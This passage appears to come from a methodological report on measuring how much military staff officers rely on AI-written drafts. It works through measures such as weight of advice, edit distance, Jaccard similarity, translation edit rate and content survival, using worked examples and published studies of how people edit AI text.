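A more ambitious approach compares whole texts. Researchers can use a language model to turn a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Passages with similar subjects and wording usually get nearby coordinates. Researchers could then measure how far an officer's final text moved along the straight line from her initial text to the draft.

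Real text vectors have hundreds of coordinates or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Put the initial text at (0,0), the draft at (4,0) and the final text at (2,3). The weight is the projection of the revision onto the line to the draft:

weight = [(final − initial) · (draft − initial)] / |draft − initial|²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Here that gives (2 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 4² = 8/16 = 0.5. This is the same calculation as the regression weight for numerical advice, except that it uses the coordinates of one text instead of many separate cases.

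The weight of 0.5 measures only the officer's movement towards the draft, which was 2 of the 4 units between her first text and the draft. She also moved 3 units at right angles to that direction, so most of her change was not towards the draft. A final text at (2,0) or (2,30) would have the same weight. With straight-line distances, Rahman and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.10, because the gap to the draft shrinks only from 4 to about 3.6. For a single number, the two formulas agree whenever the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, but for texts they can differ greatly.

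No published study appears to use this projection as a weight of advice, so it is only an illustration. In the closest work, *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) has all three texts the projection needs: a person's first note, the AI's feedback and the revised note. It reports the similarity between the two notes separately and defines the "acceptance rate" as the similarity between the feedback and the revised note. A note that resembled the feedback from the start would therefore have a high acceptance rate even if its writer changed nothing.

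The sideways movement is hard to interpret too, because either the officer's own thinking or the draft may have caused it. In one experiment, AI advice seems to have caused this kind of movement in doctors' decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose treatments from a grid, with fluids along one axis and drugs that raise blood pressure along the other. When the AI recommended a poor treatment, physicians who chose a square next to the recommended one did far better than those who chose one further away. The researchers think the recommendation prompted them to reassess the patient. A projection would attribute to the advice only the part of the change that pointed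 towards it.

### Why text distance need not follow military meaning

On the physicians' grid, a step in a given direction always means more fluid or a stronger dose, but the coordinates of a text vector have no such fixed meaning. "Hold the eastern bridge and destroy the western one" and "Hold the western bridge and destroy the eastern one" use the same words and concern the same subject, so their vectors will probably be close together even though the orders are opposite. Rewriting either sentence as a formal paragraph could move its vector further than swapping the bridges would, without changing what it tells the battalion to do.

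A shared subject accounts for much of the similarity between texts. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote one piece after seeing an AI suggestion and another without one. On a scale where 1 means the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction, average similarity to the AI text was 0.676 for pieces written after seeing it and 0.642 for pieces written without seeing it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two staffs defending the same river from the same division order would share even more vocabulary.

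A change in style can also move a text's vector. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how 86 students and three language models revised the students' essays about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback. They drew each revision as an arrow from the first version's vector to the second's. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were long and mostly pointed the same way, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. The researchers conclude that the models changed the essays' meaning, and some of their examples do show altered conclusions. But the shared direction could also come partly from a shared prose style.

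This is a serious problem for the projection in staff work. An officer's initial text might be three lines of notes, while the draft is a five-paragraph order. The line between them would then mostly reflect the change in format from notes to order. If the officer ignored the draft's plan and wrote up her own in the standard format, her final text would still fall well along that line.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. The researchers looked for traces of the messages people had received in the advice they then wrote. They removed from each message's vector the component it shared with other messages on the same dilemma, and they also compared each person's text with a source that someone else had received. A military study could do the same with several drafts for one mission, removing what the drafts share, such as the format and the river, and keeping what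 distinguishes them. Even then, the choice between the two bridges might change the vectors only slightly.

### When the officer starts from the draft

All three extensions need an initial judgement, which an officer who starts from a draft hasn't made and can't reliably supply afterwards.

Psychologists study a similar arrangement called sequential collaboration, in which each person sees the latest entry and either changes it or leaves it alone, as on Wikipedia. In *Modeling dependent group judgments*, Mayer and Heck (2025) note that in such chains of numerical estimates, changes become rarer and smaller while the estimates become more accurate. Light editing is therefore not enough to show that an editor deferred to the entry, because the entry may already have been good.

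A researcher can fit a regression to such data without an initial judgement. Rebholz (2023) models each person's final estimate as a weight multiplied by the previous entry, plus error. Suppose a draft puts a river crossing at 16 hours and the officer changes it to 14. The implied weight is 14/16, or 0.88, whether he started from the draft's figure or would have written 14 without it. To separate these cases, the researcher needs a substitute for the missing judgement. She can ask the officer for a brief estimate before he sees the draft, or use other officers' estimates to approximate his.

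### Asking for a commitment first

Before opening the draft, the officer could spend a few minutes writing down the main effort (the unit or action the plan most depends on), the chief risk and his preferred course of action. He might write that the main effort is the battalion at the eastern bridge, that the reserve may reach the western bridge too late, and that he prefers to hold the bank lightly. The researcher then checks whether each answer matches the draft and whether the officer changed it after reading. This records each officer's starting point, but only on those three items, so it would not show whether the draft also persuaded him to move the fuel point.

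More seriously, writing a commitment may change how the officer uses the draft. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed a judgement before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. When the advice was the median of other people's estimates, those who saw it first adjusted away from it and gave fewer final answers close to it. They were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for further evidence.

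The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a bonus for coming within three years. Everyone received the median guess from a separate group, but those who saw it before the photograph had less confidence in it. In the other, with 1,232 people, some received extreme advice, such as that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. People who saw the extreme figure first were drawn towards it and were less accurate than those who made their own guess first, though either order was better than having no advice.

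If officers behave in the same way, a study that asks for commitments will overstate the influence of a sensible draft and understate the influence of a wild one. It would measure a safer way of working than the staff normally uses. However, guessing an age from a photograph is very different from planning a defence, and results with text differ somewhat. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first, and much less when people had already read the reviews. On that evidence, a commitment might weaken the influence of a sensible draft as well as a wild one.

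Prior opinions can also make people too stubborn. Yaniv (2012) found that people who had formed an opinion stuck to it and used other people's estimates less accurately than "blindfolded" participants who had formed none. Rader and colleagues' results instead favour forming an opinion before seeing advice, so the benefit of committing first probably depends on the task and the quality of the advice.

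An officer's confidence in his own first answer also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when they had the lowest confidence in their own, and in 35.9% when they had the highest. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but it gives a good reason to record confidence along with each commitment, since an officer who abandons a view he was sure of has been influenced more than one who abandons a quick guess.

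An officer's first judgement can also influence the draft. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think independently before seeking advice become more likely to reveal their own view when they ask for it. An officer who has just written "hold the bank lightly" may type the same words into his prompt. The draft will then resemble his first judgement, shrinking the gap between the two that is used to calculate weight of advice. The researcher can prevent this by generating the draft from the division's order before the officer writes anything.

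### Estimating the missing judgement from a control group

The alternative leaves the officer's way of working alone. The researcher randomly assigns some officers to plan the mission without a draft and treats their answers as an estimate of what the others would have written. For a numerical decision, the formula becomes:

group weight = (mean with draft − mean without draft) / (draft − mean without draft)

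If officers without a draft allow an average of 10 hours for the crossing, and officers given a draft that lists 16 hours allow an average of 13, the group weight is 3/6, or 0.5. This figure applies only to the group. An individual officer who allowed 13 hours after seeing the draft would have a weight of 0 if she would have written 13 without it, or 0.67 if she would have written 7.

The method also needs many officers working on the same problem. Suppose individual estimates in this example have a standard deviation of 4 hours. With 20 officers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the weight would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. That result would hardly distinguish light use of the draft from near-total adoption, even though 40 trained planners would be a large sample for a military experiment.

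Sivaraman and colleagues collected control data by withholding advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. Each physician decided four to six cases, and nearly all contributed an unaided decision, for a total of 225. Among physicians given a single recommendation, the share choosing the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it. Measuring only agreement would have meant counting the whole 26.8% as reliance. The control data suggest that about three in ten of those matches would have happened anyway, assuming the advice turned nobody away from the treatment it recommended.

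Their results also show that a group average can hide the effects of advice. Physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one in 33.3% of unaided decisions and 33.2% of aided ones, because two opposite shifts cancelled out. With good advice that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, and with poor advice it rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although the increase was not statistically significant on its own. Unaided physicians also disagreed widely, choosing an average of 7.7 different treatments per case out of 14 to 16 available. Staffs planning a river defence would probably vary at least as much, which makes the average control plan a poor guess at what any one officer would have done.

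Random assignment helps only if the researcher keeps the groups as assigned. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a language model and some without. They report a nearly 70% increase in neutral essays with extensive use of the model. But the 55 people with access chose how much to use it, and 12 refused to use it for the essay. The heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. In a military study, officers who never open the draft should stay in the draft group, even though this lowers the measured effect.

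A study with enough officers could use both a control group and written commitments, asking a random half of the officers who receive drafts to write a commitment first. Comparing the two halves would show how much writing a commitment changed the plans, and comparing each half with the control group would show whether its plans had moved towards the draft. An exercise in which one staff plans one mission has no control group, so a short commitment may be the only record of what an officer thought before the draft arrived.

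## How is the surviving share of a draft calculated?

Measures of text survival compare the draft with the finished product and give a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much of the draft is left. Unlike weight of advice, they don't require a record of what an officer thought before she read the draft. A headquarters can save both texts without interrupting anyone, so these measures are the easiest to collect during a real exercise.

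The score depends heavily on the formula. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Task Force Blue attacks at 0400 to seize Objective Raven". One officer changes only the time, to 0600. Another rewrites the sentence as "At 0400 Task Force Blue will assault and capture Objective Raven". The first edit changes the order, and artillery still working to 0400 would fire two hours before the infantry moved. The second edit keeps nearly the same meaning, but most of the common formulas treat it as the larger change.

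### Counting the edits

Counted in words, the later start has an edit distance of 1, because it takes one substitution and no insertions or deletions.

The edits in the rewrite are harder to count by eye because many different sequences of edits lead from one sentence to the other. A computer uses a table to find the shortest sequence. In a shorter version of the problem, an officer changes "Blue attacks at 0400" to "At 0400 Blue attacks". The draft's words run down the side of the table and the edited words run along the top.

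| | (start) | At | 0400 | Blue | attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| at | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0400 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that turns the draft up to that row into the edited text up to that column. The top row counts insertions into an empty text, and the left-hand column counts deletions down to nothing. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

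- the cell above plus 1, for deleting the draft's word
- the cell to the left plus 1, for inserting the edited text's word
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 for a substitution or plus 0 if the two words are the same

For example, the cell where "at" meets "At" covers the change from "Blue attacks at" to "At". Coming from above gives 2 + 1, and coming from the left gives 3 + 1. The diagonal gives 2 + 0, because the words match if the program ignores capitals. The cell takes the smallest total, 2, which stands for deleting "Blue" and "attacks". The bottom right-hand cell gives the distance between the whole texts, 4.

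*Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance*, a textbook chapter on language processing, explains that the table works because many sequences of edits pass through the same intermediate text, so the program only has to store the shortest sequence that reaches each one. The program can also trace back through the cells that produced the final number to recover which words it matched, so a researcher can see where in a military order the edits fall.

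The same procedure gives a distance of 7 for the full rewrite. The shortest sequence of edits inserts "At" and "0400" at the front and keeps "Task Force Blue". Four substitutions and one deletion then change "attacks at 0400 to seize" to "will assault and capture", and "Objective Raven" stays the same.

### Turning the count into a share

Seven edits are a lot in a sentence and very few in a 2,000-word order, so researchers divide by length. A common formula is:

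text survival = 1 − edit distance / number of words in the longer text

Changing the start time leaves 1 − 1/10, or 0.90, of the draft. The rewrite has 11 words, so it leaves 1 − 7/11, or 0.36. A reader who used these scores to judge who made the plan would conclude that the officer who changed the attack time mostly kept the draft's plan and that her colleague mostly replaced it.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to researchers' edits of AI-written text and called the result reliance. They wanted to know whether people had physically edited the text. They acknowledged that the score weights every edit equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. They divided by the length of the longer text so that heavy cutting and heavy additions would both lower the score.

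That choice can give the same score to two officers who used their drafts very differently. Suppose one receives a 400-word draft and puts all of it, unchanged, into a 2,000-word order that she otherwise writes herself. Another receives a 2,000-word draft and cuts it to 400 words. Both have a distance of 1,600 and a text survival of 0.20. To tell them apart, a researcher needs both the share of the draft that is in the order and the share of the order that comes from the draft. These are 1.00 and 0.20 for the first officer, and 0.20 and 1.00 for the second.

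Text survival also depends on the unit counted and the weight given to substitutions. Changing 0400 to 0600 is one substitution in a 56-character sentence, so counting characters instead of words raises text survival from 0.90 to 0.98. *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* describes a second version of the distance measure in which replacing a word counts as 2 edits, the same as deleting one and inserting another. Under that version, the distance from "intention" to "execution", counted in letters, is 8 instead of 5. The distance for the Objective Raven rewrite becomes 11, which equals its word count, so text survival is 0.

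Researchers also clean the texts before comparing them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues converted everything to lower case, reduced words to their dictionary forms (lemmas), and removed common words such as "at", "to" and "and" (stop words). They kept negations such as "not" because removing them could reverse a sentence's meaning. Without stop words, the draft and the rewrite each have eight words and the distance between them is 4, so text survival for the rewrite rises from 0.36 to 0.50. Text survival for the later start falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88.

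Removing stop words and reducing words to their lemmas suits essays better than orders. Standard lists of stop words often include "before" and "after", so a program using one would find no difference between "attack before 0400" and "attack after 0400". If the program also removes "has" and "will" and reduces "seized" to "seize", it can't distinguish "Blue has seized Raven", which reports a completed action, from "Blue will seize Raven", which sets a task.

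### Shared words and moved phrases

The table below gives the scores from several other measures for the same two edits. All of them ignore capital letters.

| Measure | Later start | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Text survival by edit distance | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| The same, without stop words | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity, letters only | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Longest common subsequence, as a share of the draft | 0.90 | 0.50 |
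| 1 − translation edit rate | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Content survival | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The draft and the rewrite share seven words (at, 0400, task, force, blue, objective and raven) out of 14, which gives 0.50. The draft and the version with the later start time share nine out of 11, which gives 0.82.

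This measure ignores word order, so moving a phrase doesn't change the score, even though it can change who does what. For example, "Task Force Blue supports Task Force Green" and "Task Force Green supports Task Force Blue" have a Jaccard similarity of 1.00, although the commander has changed which unit is the main effort. The measure also counts each word only once, however often it appears. In a long order that mentions both 0400 and 0600 several times, replacing one 0400 with 0600 might not change the score.

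Leaving out numbers can make this worse. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* calculated Jaccard similarity using only words made up of letters and apostrophes. That did little harm in a study of essays about a short story, but in an order it would remove all times, grid references and fuel quantities. The draft and the version with the later start would then have a similarity of 1.00, because the program would have removed the only word that differs.

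The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It is the basis of ROUGE-L, a score researchers often use for machine-written summaries. For the rewrite, the list is "Task Force Blue Objective Raven", five of the draft's ten words. The phrase "at 0400" is in both sentences but has moved to the front, so the list can't include both it and "Task Force Blue".

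This measure shows fairly directly how much of the draft's text remains in sequence. Adding new sentences lowers the score if the researcher divides by the length of the final text, but not if she divides by the length of the draft. The choice makes little difference for the rewrite, which scores 0.50 when divided by draft length and 0.45 when divided by final length. For the officer who added 1,600 words to her draft, the scores would be 1.00 and 0.20.

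Translation edit rate was designed to deal with moved phrases. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced it to measure how much editing a machine translation would need to match a correct one. It counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, but moving a run of words counts as one edit, however long the run is and however far it moves. The rate is this total divided by the length of the correct translation, or by the average length if there are several.

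For a staff product, the finished order is used in place of the correct translation. Moving "at 0400" to the front of the draft counts as one edit. Changing "attacks to seize" to "will assault and capture" takes three substitutions and an insertion. The total is 5 edits over 11 words, a rate of 0.45, so the surviving share is 1 minus 0.45, or 0.55. This is well above the 0.36 from ordinary edit distance because moving the time counts as only one edit.

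Snover and colleagues count incorrect capitalization as an edit and let a phrase move only if it matches its new position exactly. "At" and "at" therefore no longer match, only "0400" can move, and the rewrite needs 6 edits instead of 5, which lowers the score to 0.45. An officer who puts unit names in capitals, as many orders do, could seem to have rewritten much of the draft.

Dividing by the length of the final text can also make the surviving share negative. If an officer cuts a 100-word draft to 20 of its own words, the edit rate is 80/20, or 4, and 1 minus the rate is −3. That can't be a share of the draft, and a few such cases would distort an average. The edit count is also approximate, because finding the best set of moves would take too long. Instead, the software repeatedly makes whichever move lowers the count most.

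Translation edit rate does not account for meaning. Snover and colleagues give an example of a translation whose meaning differs from the correct version only in the missing word "American", yet it needs 4 edits over 13 words. To address this, they had people correct the machine's text with as few changes as possible, then counted those changes. This cut the measured edit rate by a third, but the editors needed coaching to keep their changes small. Officers have no such instruction, so one who finds a clumsy sentence may retype it entirely when changing two words would have been enough, and the edit count will include every word she replaced.

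Devatine and Abraham (2024) handle moved text differently in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*. They borrow a method from file compression, which saves space by replacing repeated text with a pointer to an earlier copy. Their measure counts the pieces needed to build the final text, where each piece is either new text or the longest possible run copied from the draft or from earlier in the final text.

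Their program does this with a standard compression algorithm, but this example uses whole words. The version with the later start needs three pieces: "Task Force Blue attacks at", "0600" and "to seize Objective Raven". The rewrite needs seven: "at 0400", "Task Force Blue", "will", "assault", "and", "capture" and "Objective Raven". Moving a 300-word paragraph to another part of the order adds only a few pieces, whereas ordinary edit distance might count 300 deletions and 300 insertions.

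The method can also allow for text that an officer pastes from a known source. If she replaces the draft's account of the enemy with 200 words from the division's order, edit distance would count this as 200 words of rewriting. If the researcher adds the division's order to the draft before running the calculation, the pasted text counts as one long copied piece. Devatine and Abraham made a similar adjustment for accounting experts who had reference text to copy from, and the adjusted measure correlated more strongly with their editing time. Researchers studying military staff could do this easily, since they would already have the division's order on file.

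The piece count still puts the version with the later start closer to the draft than the rewrite is. Allowing for moves reduces the penalty for rearranging a sentence, but none of these measures accounts for the fact that "assault" and "attack" mean roughly the same thing while 0400 and 0600 are different times.

### Comparing meaning with text vectors

Text vectors, also called embeddings, are meant to count reworded text as a match. Researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table omits this measure because the result depends on the model that produces the vectors. A good model should produce similar vectors for "assault and capture" and "attacks to seize". It is much less certain that the vectors would also reflect the change of time.

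*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models represent numbers. Each of the 1,000 test items had a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in a figure, such as 20% or 5%. A model passed an item if its vector for the correct answer was closer to its vector for the question than the wrong answer's vector was. On average, the models passed 54% of the items, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with some number formats, but averaged exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

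These results don't show directly how a model would treat 0400 and 0600. The sentences were about finance, and Deng and colleagues left out dates and times because comparing them is more complicated. The test also compared answers with a question, rather than a draft with its edited version, so a changed number might move the vector, but not in the right direction. Still, a researcher has little reason to expect the size of the movement to reflect the size of the change. Changing a fuel figure from 3,000 litres to 9,000 might affect the score no more than changing it to 3,100.

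Reversing a sentence's meaning can also have little effect on the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences saying that funding may be available for a grant programme. They differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that examples like this make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually reverse a statement by adding or changing a word but restate it by replacing many, so a simple comparison confuses changes in meaning with changes in wording. In all 180 simple comparisons, reversing a decision moved the embedding less than restating it did. When the reversal and the restatement shared similar amounts of wording with the original, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

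The embeddings therefore carry some information about reversed meaning, but differences in wording can obscure it. Staff work resembles the simple comparison, because an officer often changes a plan by editing one number or place name, while restating the same plan changes many words. Researchers can match the amount of shared wording in a laboratory, but they can't control how officers edit real orders.

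The size of the passages also matters. If a researcher makes one vector for the whole order, a change to one sentence will hardly move it. Comparing sentences or paragraphs separately, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, makes a local change easier to find. The researcher then has to match sentences in the order to sentences in the draft, which is difficult when an officer has split one sentence into three or merged two paragraphs.

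### Counting claims

Content survival avoids wording as far as possible. A researcher breaks the draft into separate claims or decisions, then checks whether the final product still makes each one. It is a form of what Ibrahim and colleagues call component-level acceptance. The Objective Raven sentence contains four decisions:

| Decision in the draft | Later start | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force Blue makes the attack | kept | kept |
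| The attack starts at 0400 | changed | kept |
| The target is Objective Raven | kept | kept |
| Blue is to take the objective | kept | kept |

The later start keeps three of the four, for a content survival of 0.75, and the rewrite keeps all four. Content survival is the only measure in the comparison that puts the rewrite closer to the draft than the later start, and it also shows what changed.

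However, the score depends on how finely she divides the text. Someone who treated the whole sentence as one decision would score the later start 0, and someone who counted the objective's name and location as separate decisions would score it 0.80. She also has to decide when two wordings mean the same thing. US Army doctrine defines "seize" specifically, so a strict coder might mark "capture" as a changed task and reduce the rewrite's score to 0.75.

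Martin-Boyle and colleagues used a language model to extract claims from scientific papers, and their prompt could be a starting point for extracting claims from orders. Each claim had to contain a single point, be faithful to the source and make sense on its own, which means replacing words like "it" with what they refer to. It also had to be checkable against evidence. Much of an order consists of instructions such as "seize Objective Raven", which are neither true nor false, so a military version would have to drop that last requirement or rewrite each instruction as a decision.

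Their program found 88% of the claims that people had marked in one set of biomedical texts, but only 63% of the claims it extracted matched a marked claim. The researchers say most of the unmatched claims were valid, and many came from the program splitting a sentence that the annotators had counted as one claim. The program is good enough to help a human coder. But if it were used for an automatic score and divided the draft more finely than the order, decisions could seem to disappear when only the splitting had changed. It would be safer to take a fixed list of decisions from the draft and search the order for each one.

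Counting also gives every decision the same weight. In an order with 200 decisions, moving the attack from 0400 to 0600 would reduce content survival by 0.005, the same as changing a radio frequency. The researcher could give more weight to decisions that others depend on, but she should choose the weights before seeing which decisions the officers changed. Decisions that the officers added need a separate count, since a score based on the draft's list can't include them. The score also can't show that the draft and the order both omitted something important, such as a route for evacuating casualties.

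### Tables and map graphics

All these measures compare strings of words, but orders usually contain tables and come with map graphics. A program has to turn a table into a line of text before any of the text measures can be applied to it. For a table of units and start times, reading across the rows would put each unit next to its time, while reading down the columns would put all the units before all the times. If the order's table swaps the rows and columns of the draft's table, edit distance will show heavy rewriting even if every entry is the same. For the same reason, text survival will be low if an officer turns a paragraph into a table.

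Map graphics cause the opposite error. Suppose the draft includes a map with Objective Raven on the east side of a town, and an officer moves the objective to the west side. The sentence "Task Force Blue attacks at 0400 to seize Objective Raven" is unchanged, so its text survival is 1.00, but the task force will attack a different place.

A coder can measure content survival in tables and maps by treating each table entry and each map symbol as a decision, for instance "Objective Raven is at this grid reference". The coder also has to set how far a symbol must move before the decision counts as changed. Moving a boundary 50 metres to follow a road may be tidying, but moving it the same distance across a bridge changes which battalion defends the bridge.

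### Subtracting the resemblance that was already there

Two orders for the same mission will be similar even if their writers never saw the same draft. They follow the same five-paragraph format and use the same doctrinal phrases. They also repeat large parts of the division's order, including its account of the enemy, the names of objectives and the mission. A language model working from the division's order will repeat much of this too, so if a finished order contains those words, the officer might have taken them from either the draft or the division's order.

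Baseline similarity is the similarity between a draft and products written by people who never saw it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, the pieces written without AI provide this baseline. Their average Jaccard similarity to the AI text was 0.093, compared with 0.108 for pieces whose writers could see the AI text, so most of the overlap would have occurred even if those writers had not seen it.

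The same subtraction works for orders. In an invented experiment, 40 staffs plan the river defence from the same division order, and the researcher gives the same draft to 20 of them, chosen at random. She then compares all 40 orders with that draft, paragraph by paragraph.

| Paragraph | Text survival with the draft | Baseline similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
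| Mission | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Execution | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sustainment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Command and signal | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Without the baseline, the mission paragraph would appear to draw most on the draft and the execution paragraph least. Subtracting the baseline reverses their positions. The division had largely settled the mission, so staffs that never saw the draft wrote nearly the same mission paragraph, but they described the execution of the plan in quite different words. The subtraction reduces the overall average from 0.71 to 0.15. Execution is usually the longest paragraph, so weighting the paragraphs by length would make the second figure larger.

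When the baseline is high, subtraction leaves little room for a difference to show. The mission paragraph could not have risen by more than 0.15, since the maximum score is 1.00. Dividing each difference by the room above the baseline gives 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for mission and 0.35/0.80 = 0.44 for execution, which are fairly close. Reporting the original scores along with the difference lets readers do either calculation.

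The baseline is useful only if it has the same mission, division order, format and scoring formula. Orders from last year's exercise would share the format and doctrine but not the river, bridges or enemy units. The baseline would then be too low, and the researcher would attribute to the draft a resemblance that came from the mission. Content survival also needs a baseline. If the division had already ordered Task Force Blue to take Objective Raven at 0400, staffs without the draft would match all four of its decisions.

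When only one staff plans the mission, the finished order can be compared with several drafts instead of a baseline, as suggested earlier for text vectors. The same model generates all the drafts from the division's order, and the staff sees only one. If the finished order is clearly closer to that draft than to the others, the extra similarity probably comes from the staff having seen it. This comparison would miss anything that all the drafts had in common. For example, if every draft put the reserve behind the eastern bridge, the comparison could not show whether the staff took that idea from the model.

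## What have studies of edited drafts found?

Researchers have studied how people reuse model-written text in literature reviews, essays, city council decisions, apology letters, short stories and camera advertisements. Most of the texts were no longer than a few hundred words, and none was a staff product. The studies measure reuse with different formulas, so a score of 0.7 in one does not mean the same as 0.7 in another. They are still useful here because they show whether and how the surviving share of a draft changes with trust, time pressure and incentives.

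### Lower trust without more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to help researchers check a language model's answers about scientific papers. The program splits the answer and the papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims match a paper and which relevant claims the answer left out. The team compared PaperTrail with an ordinary interface, in which clicking a sentence in the answer shows the passage it came from.

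Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each completed two tasks, one with each interface. In one task, they edited a model's draft of about 300 words comparing four papers on Mars exploration. In the other, they edited a draft of similar length defending one of the papers against critical reviewers. They could ask the model about the papers as they worked, and had a suggested time of about 20 minutes per task.

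After each task, participants rated their trust in the model. The average was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant fall. However, participants did not edit the model's text more heavily with PaperTrail. Text survival, calculated from edit distance, was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which was not a significant difference.

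PaperTrail may still have affected editing. Text survival varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.29, so a study of only 26 people could easily have missed a real change of 0.1 in either direction.

With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text. The correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With PaperTrail it was only 0.06. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that showing evidence for each claim may have weakened the link between trust and editing. That is plausible, but the estimates are rough and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 0.2 to 0.8 for the ordinary interface and about −0.35 to 0.45 for PaperTrail).

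More than half of the participants mentioned time constraints in their comments. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint" and spent less time checking the results. The software added to the time pressure, because a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. Another participant left the draft unedited but asked the model several questions to check its accuracy. This person's text survival is 1.00, which counts as full reliance in the study despite these checks.

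Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that some people may have kept the text because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of errors. They did not grade the edited texts, so nobody knows whether the edits removed mistakes or whether heavier editing would have improved the texts.

Thirty-eight people completed the study, but the researchers excluded 12 of them. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface, some had typed gibberish, and some said the slow system had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers decided whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which is good practice for comparing two interfaces but less suitable for estimating how much of a draft people normally keep. A headquarters would most want to know about officers who hand in a draft after a few minutes without checking it. If any of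 the 12 did the same, excluding them lowered the average text survival.

### Taking direction and taking wording

Unlike PaperTrail, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* has a baseline similarity for its scores. The study's 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry, and each then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without.

In the analytical task, participants judged whether the man was wise to keep the appointment, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the last scene from his friend's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline with a short note on what to focus on. Participants wrote in a separate box beside the suggestion, so they weren't editing a draft directly.

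The researchers compared each text with the suggestion on shared words (using Jaccard similarity), meaning (using text vectors), grammatical patterns, and the mix of positive, negative and neutral sentiment. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the texts written without a suggestion.

| Measure | Complete answer: not seen | Complete answer: seen | Outline: not seen | Outline: seen |
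|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128* | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Grammatical patterns | 0.035 | 0.061* | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147* | 0.011 | 0.036* |

The complete answer raised three of the four scores significantly, while the outline raised only one. People may borrow more from finished prose than from an outline, but the difference in scores doesn't establish this because the two tasks also differed. A writer could also follow all five of the outline's points in order and still share few words with it, because the outline is a list of headings and the text is a scene from a story. Similarly, a model's outline of a scheme of manoeuvre might shape a planner's whole plan but leave little trace in the wording.

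The participants' own accounts are consistent with these results. Thirty-seven of the 47 said they had used the suggestion. Of those, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. Twenty-eight of the 47 said they would have done the task differently without the suggestion. Fifteen people mentioned different ideas or content, and 11 mentioned different wording or grammar.

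These answers are some evidence that people took ideas as well as phrases from the suggestion, but the participants were guessing what they would have written without it. The measure closest to meaning did not rise significantly in either task. The study does not show whether the text vectors were too coarse to detect the borrowed ideas, as earlier examples suggest they might be, or whether people overstated how much the suggestion had changed their thinking.

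The suggestions didn't clearly save time. People who saw the complete answer took 18.2 minutes on average, compared with 15.2 for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. The researchers think people may have put less effort into producing text and more into judging the suggestion.

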